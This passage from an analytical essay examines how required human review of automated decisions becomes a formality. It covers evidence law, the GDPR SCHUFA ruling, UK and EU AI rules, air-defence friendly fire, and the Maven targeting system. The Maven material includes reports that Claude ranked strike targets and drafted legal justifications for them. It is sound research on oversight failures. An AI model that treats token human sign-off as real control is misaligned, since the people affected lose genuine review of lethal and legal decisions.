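Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes a different solution. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that existing rules mostly work when experts present AI evidence. But no rule squarely stops other witnesses, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would fill this gap with hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee doubts that hearsay law applies, because its remedy is to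 cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But second-hand statements are normally inadmissible because the person who made them isn't there to be cross-examined, so the committee's point could equally support Bellin.

The proposal now looks unlikely to become law soon. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that invited experts at an October 2026 meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

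### The cost of proving that computers work

The case for a presumption rests mostly on the volume of computer evidence. Such evidence now appears in prosecutions for fraud, rape and driving offences, and the Ministry of Justice notes that bringing back section 69 unchanged could cover every text message and email. Suppose prosecutors rely on computer evidence in 100,000 cases a year and a technician needs three hours to certify the system in each case. Certification would take 300,000 hours a year, the work of about 180 full-time staff, and nearly all of that time would be spent on evidence that nobody disputes. Victims and defendants would also wait longer for a trial. Defence lawyers might demand proof only to cause delay, knowing that a busy prosecutor might drop the case.

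If defendants dispute the computer in one case out of a hundred, prosecutors could spend 100 hours on each disputed case and the total would be a third of that. It is hard to choose a trigger for this work that an honest defendant can meet without inside knowledge and that others can't abuse. The Law Commission thought a low threshold would do this, but it failed in the Horizon cases because a defendant needed records to raise even a modest doubt, and the Post Office held those records or could get them from Fujitsu.

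A presumption is also easier to justify when somebody independent has tested the machine. British police can use a breathalyser reading as evidence only if the government has approved that type of device, and a driver who disputes the reading has to overcome a record of testing. Horizon had no comparable approval, yet the courts presumed that both were working.

Some proposals would therefore treat different kinds of software differently. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in law enforcement, distinguishes simple rule-based systems from semi-automated tools and complex probabilistic AI. It would require anyone relying on software-generated evidence to prove that the evidence is reliable, but would treat recordings of what people did as a separate category. Sorting systems by complexity is useful, but complexity is a poor guide to risk, as Robodebt showed with calculations that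 used only long division.

According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a committee in Ontario has proposed requiring parties who offer AI-generated evidence in civil cases to disclose the system, how it was trained and the prompts they used. The proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval in November 2026. Some Toronto lawyers argue that the existing rules are enough.

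In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and eight colleagues, including Mason, sent the Ministry of Justice what may be the most practical proposal for England. In the first of two stages, a party relying on a computer would disclose routine material, such as the system's list of known errors, its audits and its record of changes. The party would have to prove that the system had been reliable only if this material was missing or revealed a relevant problem. A well-run organisation keeps such records anyway, so the first stage should be cheap in most cases. A defendant would not have to guess at a fault before seeing the records. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors for Horizon, and the Post Office initially resisted disclosing it even in the *Bates* litigation.

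## How required human review can become a formality

Other laws try to limit a machine's power by requiring a person to make the decision. A person may notice a fact the software left out, and can listen to the family and give reasons that a court can examine. But the requirement can make deference to the software look legitimate. If the county has to show only that a caseworker approved every visit, a caseworker who approves each one in ten seconds satisfies the rule, and the county can tell families that a person decided.

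### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion to depart from the machine's output, and seven require "meaningful" human input. A rule against solely automated decisions may stop applying once an official signs the decision. A rule that stresses discretion helps only if officials use that discretion well. Requiring "meaningful" input is stricter, but people still have to be capable of providing it.

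Green first objects that people generally can't do what these policies ask. They follow wrong outputs and override right ones, as many of the experiments described earlier also found. He also objects that an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify a flawed or controversial tool. In the *Loomis* case, for example, Wisconsin's judges could keep using a secret scoring method partly because they remained free to disagree with the score. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed, which makes her a moral crumple zone.

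Suppose a county council approves software because a caseworker will check every report, and the software is wrong on 200 of 1,000 reports. If the caseworkers catch 10% of the errors, 180 remain, each with a caseworker's signature on it. The council can point to those signatures when families complain.

The first objection is too sweeping if it means people always oversee machines badly. The Allegheny County screeners noticed many distorted scores, and people improved on the AI in experiments where they were already better at the task. But an agency that has never tested its staff doesn't know whether they are like those screeners or like the bail judges. The second objection is harder to check, because it depends on which tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human review.

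### How a procedure becomes proof of compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how organisations can come to define their own legal duties. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it regulates. Edelman (2016) develops the theory in *Working Law*, a book about American laws against discrimination at work.

The process starts with a law that forbids employers to discriminate but specifies little about what they must do to comply. Lawyers and personnel managers warn employers about lawsuits and recommend procedures to prevent them. Employers then adopt grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, and copy one another until most large employers have them. Managers run these procedures with the firm's interests in mind, and may treat a complaint about discrimination as a clash of personalities.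 When an employee sues, the employer shows the court its procedures. If the judge infers from them that the employer treated people fairly, the court has adopted the employers' idea of compliance, and other firms have another reason to copy the procedures.

Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such procedures over the period. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, and when they would otherwise have had to rule on something in the organisation that nobody could observe. The opinions can't show how often this led to a wrong result, since some grievance procedures do protect employees. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

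A sign-off box could make required human review a formality. Suppose a statute requires "meaningful" human review, and a county's lawyer adds a box to the screen that reads "I have considered the score and all other relevant information". Staff have to tick it to close a report, and after a year the county has 100,000 ticks. When a family sues, the county produces its log, and the judge accepts that somebody reviewed the case. Neighbouring counties then add the same box.

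This is an inference from employment law, because Edelman's evidence concerns discrimination cases. But conditions here would also favour judicial deference, because nobody can observe whether a caseworker thought about a file before she ticked the box, and families under investigation rarely have much influence. The record on automated decisions so far is more encouraging, since regulators and judges have sometimes refused to accept an organisation's own description of who decides.

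### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

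The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does little. European regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2019 guidance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to override it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions might count as solely automated. Evidence of genuine assessment matters because a low override rate proves little by itself.

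The leading judgment on Article 22 arose from a case in Germany, where a lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

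In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even when the lender makes the final decision on the loan. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

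The Court treated the score itself, which was produced without human involvement, as the decision. It therefore did not need to ask how carefully the bank's staff reviewed applications. Even if a bank had a clerk sign every refusal, the score would still count as a decision as long as low scores nearly always led to refusal.

This conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the same conclusion would hold if a low score led to refusal in 80% of cases, or 60%. A high percentage could also mean that the clerks checked every applicant and nearly always agreed with the score. The argument about missing explanations is also weaker if one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, as the invented county does with software it runs itself. Scoring can continue in Germany if a national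 law authorises it, although the German court seriously doubted that the existing law did so validly.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

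The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

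The change may reduce the incentive to pretend that a person decides. Under the old rule, an employer could get around a prohibition by adding a token reviewer, whereas now doing so only lets the employer avoid providing the safeguards. A rejected applicant is better off if the employer admits that the software decided, because she can then contest the result.

Employers do not always admit, or even realise, that their human review is a formality. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most said their recruitment software only supported decisions, but in *Meaningful human involvement* the ICO concluded that in practice they were using it to make solely automated ones. It gives the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's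 answers and a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before clicking the button to reject them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

One manager can therefore make a human decision about one candidate and an automated decision about the next, and her average review time would hide the difference. Suppose she spends ten minutes each on 40 green candidates, two minutes each on 60 amber ones and five seconds each on 100 red ones. Her average is more than two and a half minutes per candidate, but half of the candidates got five seconds. A regulator would need the review times for each colour.

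The finding also casts doubt on official estimates of how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making, and takes this to mean that many systems retain some human involvement. It also reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs. If those organisations are like the employers the ICO questioned, some of that checking would not count as meaningful, and more than 1% of businesses would be automating decisions.

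The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what a reviewer must do. She should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the ability, discretion and authority to change the outcome. She also needs enough training to understand the system's limits. Every decision about a person needs this review, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should keep a record of her involvement.

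Requiring review of every case is legally simple, but it may not catch the most errors. When errors are rare, people who check everything tend to stop looking carefully. An organisation with little staff time might catch more by openly automating the simple cases and thoroughly reviewing the doubtful or disputed ones. The new Act allows this, as long as the organisation provides the safeguards.

Ministers could also weaken the test. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, and could declare that ticking a box is always or never enough. The Act already sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A sign-off box provides that opportunity even if the person ticking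 it never reads the file.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to address the problem in advance, by designing high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

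Statutes rarely name a psychological problem like this, but awareness did little to protect the students in Skitka's experiment. A developer could display the warning "This system can make mistakes" on every screen and claim to have made reviewers aware, even as they kept accepting wrong outputs. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition on a street camera, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That may help if both people actually compare the faces, but a second crew member did not reduce automation errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

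A regulator could do more with the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". It could ask the developer for a trial in which typical users worked with a system that was sometimes wrong, and check how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly overrode. Testing only whether users could find the override button would show that they can disagree with the system, but not that they do so when they should.

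Regulators cannot enforce these rules yet because the EU has postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### What review can do besides catching errors

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching the machine's errors. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on decisions in the British public sector, notes that human review is often still a legal duty even when a decision falls outside Article 22. A reviewer can give the family reasons that they can dispute, and can answer a tribunal's questions about what she knew and why she acted. Green also discusses due process and justice in the individual case as reasons for keeping officials in such decisions, and neither reason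 depends on how many outcomes the officials change.

This is a good argument for review that produces real reasons, but a weak one for a sign-off box, because a caseworker who never read the file can only tell the tribunal that the score was high. Her sign-off may even harm the family, who might have challenged the software if they had known that the decision was based on its score alone.

Review also works better after someone has objected. Suppose the county orders 1,000 visits on the software's recommendation and 50 of them are mistakes. Half of the 50 families object, and so do 5% of the other 950. The reviewer has about 73 cases, and the software was wrong in roughly a third of them, compared with one in 20 of the original thousand. If she spends an hour on each, she needs 73 hours, whereas reading all 1,000 files at 20 minutes each would take 333. The families also tell her facts that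 are not in the files. If she catches 60% of the mistakes among these cases, she corrects 15, and if she wrongly cancels 4% of the justified visits, she cancels about two.

The other 25 wrongly visited families get no help, and they are likely to be the ones with less time, less confidence or poorer English. Objections also come too late unless the county waits for them before it visits, which it can't do if a child may be in danger. And if the software wrongly gives a low score to a report about an injured child, the child is unlikely to appeal. So the county would need to review low scores carefully before closing reports, even if it relied mainly on objections to correct needless visits.

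### Testing whether a review is real

The ICO's draft guidance covers most of what a reviewer needs, but its five criteria do not mention time. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Even a well-trained caseworker with full authority can't review a file in four minutes if it needs 20.

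An organisation can easily produce documents that make a token review look real, so a regulator would have to ask for better evidence:

| What the reviewer needs | Evidence that a token review can also produce | More convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A policy that allows overrides | Overrides that took effect without harming the reviewer's record |
| Time | An average time per case | Time spent on cases at each score level, compared with the time a full reading takes |
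| Information | A link to the full file | Reviewers who notice when the file contradicts the score |
| Competence | A training certificate | Good decisions on old cases without the score |

A regulator could also directly measure how much a score influences reviewers. It could give each of 100 made-up job applications to two hiring managers, choosing at random which one sees a green label and which sees a red one. If 60 applications go through with a green label and only 15 with a red one, the label accounts for the difference of 45, because both managers read the same answers. Some difference is reasonable, since a reliable score is useful information. But if almost no applications with a red label got through, however good the answers, the employer could hardly claim that its managers were making the decisions.

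Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before it starts using the algorithm. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. He calls this institutional oversight because it shifts the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the agency.

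The invented county could run such a trial on closed reports whose outcomes it knows, comparing the software alone, caseworkers alone and caseworkers with the software. Judging by the pooled experiments described earlier, many agencies would probably fail to show that their reviewers improve on the machine. If the county's trial failed to show this, it might still buy the software, but it could no longer tell the council that caseworkers would catch the software's mistakes. It would have to defend the software's error rate and find another way to correct the errors, such as a proper appeal.

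Such a trial costs money, and a small county might have to rely on one run elsewhere with different staff and families. The results would also go out of date as the software changed and the caseworkers lost practice. Green's remedy could itself become a formality, in the way Edelman described, if consultants began selling a standard report that every council accepted. The county could make this less likely by publishing the catch and spoil rates with the conclusion and repeating the trial every year with its current staff.

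## What the record shows about deference in armed forces

Armed forces rarely publish how many of a machine's mistakes their staff catch. Outsiders rely mostly on accidents, leaked accounts of investigations and a little experimental work. Accidents are a skewed sample, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false alarm. But accident inquiries give more detail than most offices record about their own mistakes. Air-defence crews have also worked since the 1980s with machines that can fire by themselves.

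### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide their own missiles to intercept them. Operators can identify each radar track themselves from its position, speed and electronic emissions, and from its reply to a coded radio query known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). They can also leave identification to the machine and decide only whether to fire. In the most automatic mode, the machine fires at anything that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems in their 2024 report because the Army and the Navy had taught their crews to use similar machines in very different ways.

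In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode and stressed how little time a crew has to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said that Patriot training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgment. Crews also knew of Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts later disputed how many Iraqi missiles it had hit.

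During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and fired only after an operator approved the engagement. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues called a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

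The Army's default made sense for ballistic missiles, but less sense when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. As with Horizon's false shortfalls, even a tiny error rate matters when there are many ordinary cases. If a battery tracks 50,000 friendly flights and mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile, a crew drilled to fire on every alarm will shoot at five friendly aircraft. A crew that asks a neighbouring unit about a track whenever it has a few seconds to spare might save some of them without letting a missile through.

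Deference was only part of the problem. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine". It faulted the displays and software as well as the operating philosophy, and a poor display can mislead even an operator who distrusts the machine. The case is also weak evidence of deskilling. If the critics were right about the drills, many operators had never learned to judge a doubtful track, but Kahn and colleagues cite no test of how well crews in 2003 or earlier could identify aircraft without the machine.

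The Navy tended to rely on the crew more than on the machine. Several trained sailors work to identify each track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so distrusting the machine did not make them slower to fire.

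### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

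This was the opposite of the Patriot shootdowns, since the machine was right and the crew were wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the case to illustrate the harm algorithm aversion can do, and says the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 report says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew read the data correctly and disbelieved it, they trusted Aegis too little. If they misread it under stress, they might have made the same mistake even with complete trust in the machine, and a clearer display would have helped more than training about trust.

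The comparison makes it plausible that crews learn from their service how far to trust a machine, because the machines were so alike. But no one can tell from three shootdowns in two different wars which service's approach was safer. The Vincennes shootdown also doesn't show that the Navy's doctrine was at fault. The manual dates from three years later, so it can't have influenced the crew, though it may reflect older habits.

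The Vincennes case is relevant to deskilling because it shows that practice does not always prevent mistakes. The Navy kept its sailors involved in identifying aircraft, but they still misidentified one in the few minutes when it mattered most.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested deference directly. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers, to take a survey in return for a tiny bonus on a course grade. The 236 who completed it took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

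Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to identify each as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, who was described on screen as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In a few rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

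The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Both estimates are about twice the raw rates, but cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

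Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias had not made them more willing to accept good advice. However, participants counted as "rejecting" advice whenever they did not switch answers. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that it also included advice that agreed. AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, almost the same as the 516 analysed.

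If all those trials are in the total, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer counts as having rejected the advice. The advice was right in about half the trials, or roughly 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. They had scored 77% in practice, so the AI had probably agreed with them in most of the 229. The 44.4% is therefore a poor measure of algorithm aversion, and its closeness to the civilian figure is weak evidence that the two groups are equally averse.

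The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not explain it. Civilians scored only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment allows for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also knew more about AI, yet participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. That counts against the researchers' suggestion that education about AI explains the gap.

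One result suggests that cadets adjusted their trust to the adviser. Across all the rounds, they switched answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made hardly any difference. Among the civilians, neither description made a significant difference. The cadets gained nothing by heeding the testing label in the experiment, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. In a real unit, heeding the label would help only if it were accurate.

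The two samples were also taken three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft had not become any easier and that most people still knew little about AI, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out a change in how people treat AI advice. The experiment also did not test omission errors, because it gave participants no chance to show what they would do if the AI failed to raise an alert. A cadet who resists bad advice for 12 minutes might not resist it after a year in a targeting unit. The study could not measure deskilling, since no one had used the system long enough to forget how to work without it.

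### Lavender and the commanders' threshold

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which the army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied that a machine was choosing its targets. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

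Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. They make these points in a brief footnote and call the wider controversy beyond the scope of their paper, so the footnote hardly settles the matter.

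The two explanations can also both be true, because a lower threshold leaves less time to review each name. Suppose that at a strict threshold, a system marks 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Commanders relax the threshold, and it marks 3,000, 450 of them wrongly. If the analysts have 200 hours, their time for each name falls from 12 minutes to four. With a catch rate of 40%, they would miss 30 errors before the change and 270 after it. If the shorter reviews halve the catch rate, they would miss 360. The lower threshold alone adds 240 missed errors, and the shorter reviews add another 90.

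The remedy depends on who made the decision. An analyst who approves a name without checking it is deferring to the machine, but a commander who knows the error rate and accepts it has judged how many wrong deaths are tolerable. He may fully understand the software's limits, and training analysts to be sceptical would do little to change his decision. Neither account reports whether the analysts could still have judged a target well with enough time, so Lavender is not evidence of deskilling.

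### Maven in the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command, which ran the American operation, relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, and helps staff choose targets and match weapons to them. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several sources who said Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets for commanders.

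Officials have confirmed less than that. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said "a variety of advanced AI tools" were sifting through data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI was "not making lethal decisions".

A ranked list influences the decision before anyone approves a strike, though Hegseth may be right about who approved the strikes. If the list has 3,000 entries and commanders have time for the first 1,000, the ranking has already excluded the other 2,000, and nobody has to approve leaving them out. A drafted justification raises a similar problem, because the lawyer has to find what it left out without first forming a view from the evidence. No published figures show how often commanders reordered the list or lawyers rejected a draft.

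American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes this as more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. It counts 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 targets after one month, or roughly 430 a day.

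A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure the time anyone spent on a target, because staff can work in parallel and they prepared many targets before the war began. Giving each of 1,000 targets a 20-minute review would take 333 hours, which 42 people could complete in one eight-hour day. Whether Central Command had those people and gave them the time matters more than the pace of the strikes.

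Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a strike may lack the time or information to challenge the machine. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", she said. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

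None of them gave a figure for how often staff deferred, and the Pentagon may not be able to supply one. Its inspector general had found in May that its programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, and that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on such harm. Without records of which strikes went wrong, nobody can calculate what share of errors staff caught.

Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to encourage deference because the models write fluently and give precise coordinates. They also predict the opposite problem, that operators will bypass a model if no one has worked out how it fails. Both could happen in the same command, but their article is a commentary and reports no observations of operators.

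In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the former US official Steven Feldstein says leaders have made a different kind of mistake by confusing the speed and scale of strikes with military success. This is close to the loss of judgment Hovd expected among military leaders, in which each strike looks acceptable and nobody questions the total. However, leaders overvalued bombing long before they had AI, so the software may only have made an old error easier.

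Staffing poses the clearest risk to skill. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If armed forces staff their units at that level, far fewer people will learn to build a target list by hand. That is a forecast, though, and no published test shows that officers who use Maven have become worse at targeting without it.

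### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what the public knows about it comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials who took part in the inquiry.

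The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Someone entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to take hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

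According to the officials, some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual omission error. A caseworker who closes a report because the software raised no flag is at least relying on software that is supposed to raise flags. Some Central Command staff seem to have been reassured when Maven gave no warning, even though nobody had built it to give that warning. Maven could have worked as designed and still made them less careful. That would also reconcile the officials' account with that of former officers who told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

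The effect of the deference is harder to judge. The database had been wrong for years, so a list made by hand from the same records could also have included the school. People with more time might have looked at a recent picture, but they might also have trusted the database. The Pentagon had recently cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one such specialist at Central Command instead of ten, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. The cuts removed people who knew how to check a target, but they do not count as deskilling because they were a political choice, not a result of Maven doing the work.

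United Nations investigators found in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They did not accept the outdated record as an excuse, and found that the failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Because their finding concerns what the attackers should have checked, it applies whether a person or a program put the school on the list.

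Nobody has established publicly whether Claude handled the Minab entry, whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list, or how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the target. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but that leaves open how much the person knew. In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting.

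After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some, according to a person familiar with the work. Whether it makes strikes safer depends on what staff do when it raises no flag. Suppose that ten targets in 1,000 rest on outdated records and that staff would find five of them unaided. If staff stop looking once they have the software, three get through when it finds seven, but six get through when it finds only four, one more than without it. Central Command could test this by planting outdated records in a training exercise and counting how many reach the final list.

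## How military policy, procedure and the law of war could make deference standard

The invented county ordered its staff to accept the software's recommendation unless a supervisor signed an override. The US armed forces have no publicly known order like this for choosing targets. American leaders have told the forces to adopt AI quickly, but officers can still reject its advice. Funding rules, targeting doctrine, staff cuts or the law of war could make that difficult in practice. Some of these changes are already in official documents, and others are only predictions.

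### Orders to adopt AI

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told officials to arrange with vendors for the forces to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. His list of possible "blockers" included testing and certification. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend.

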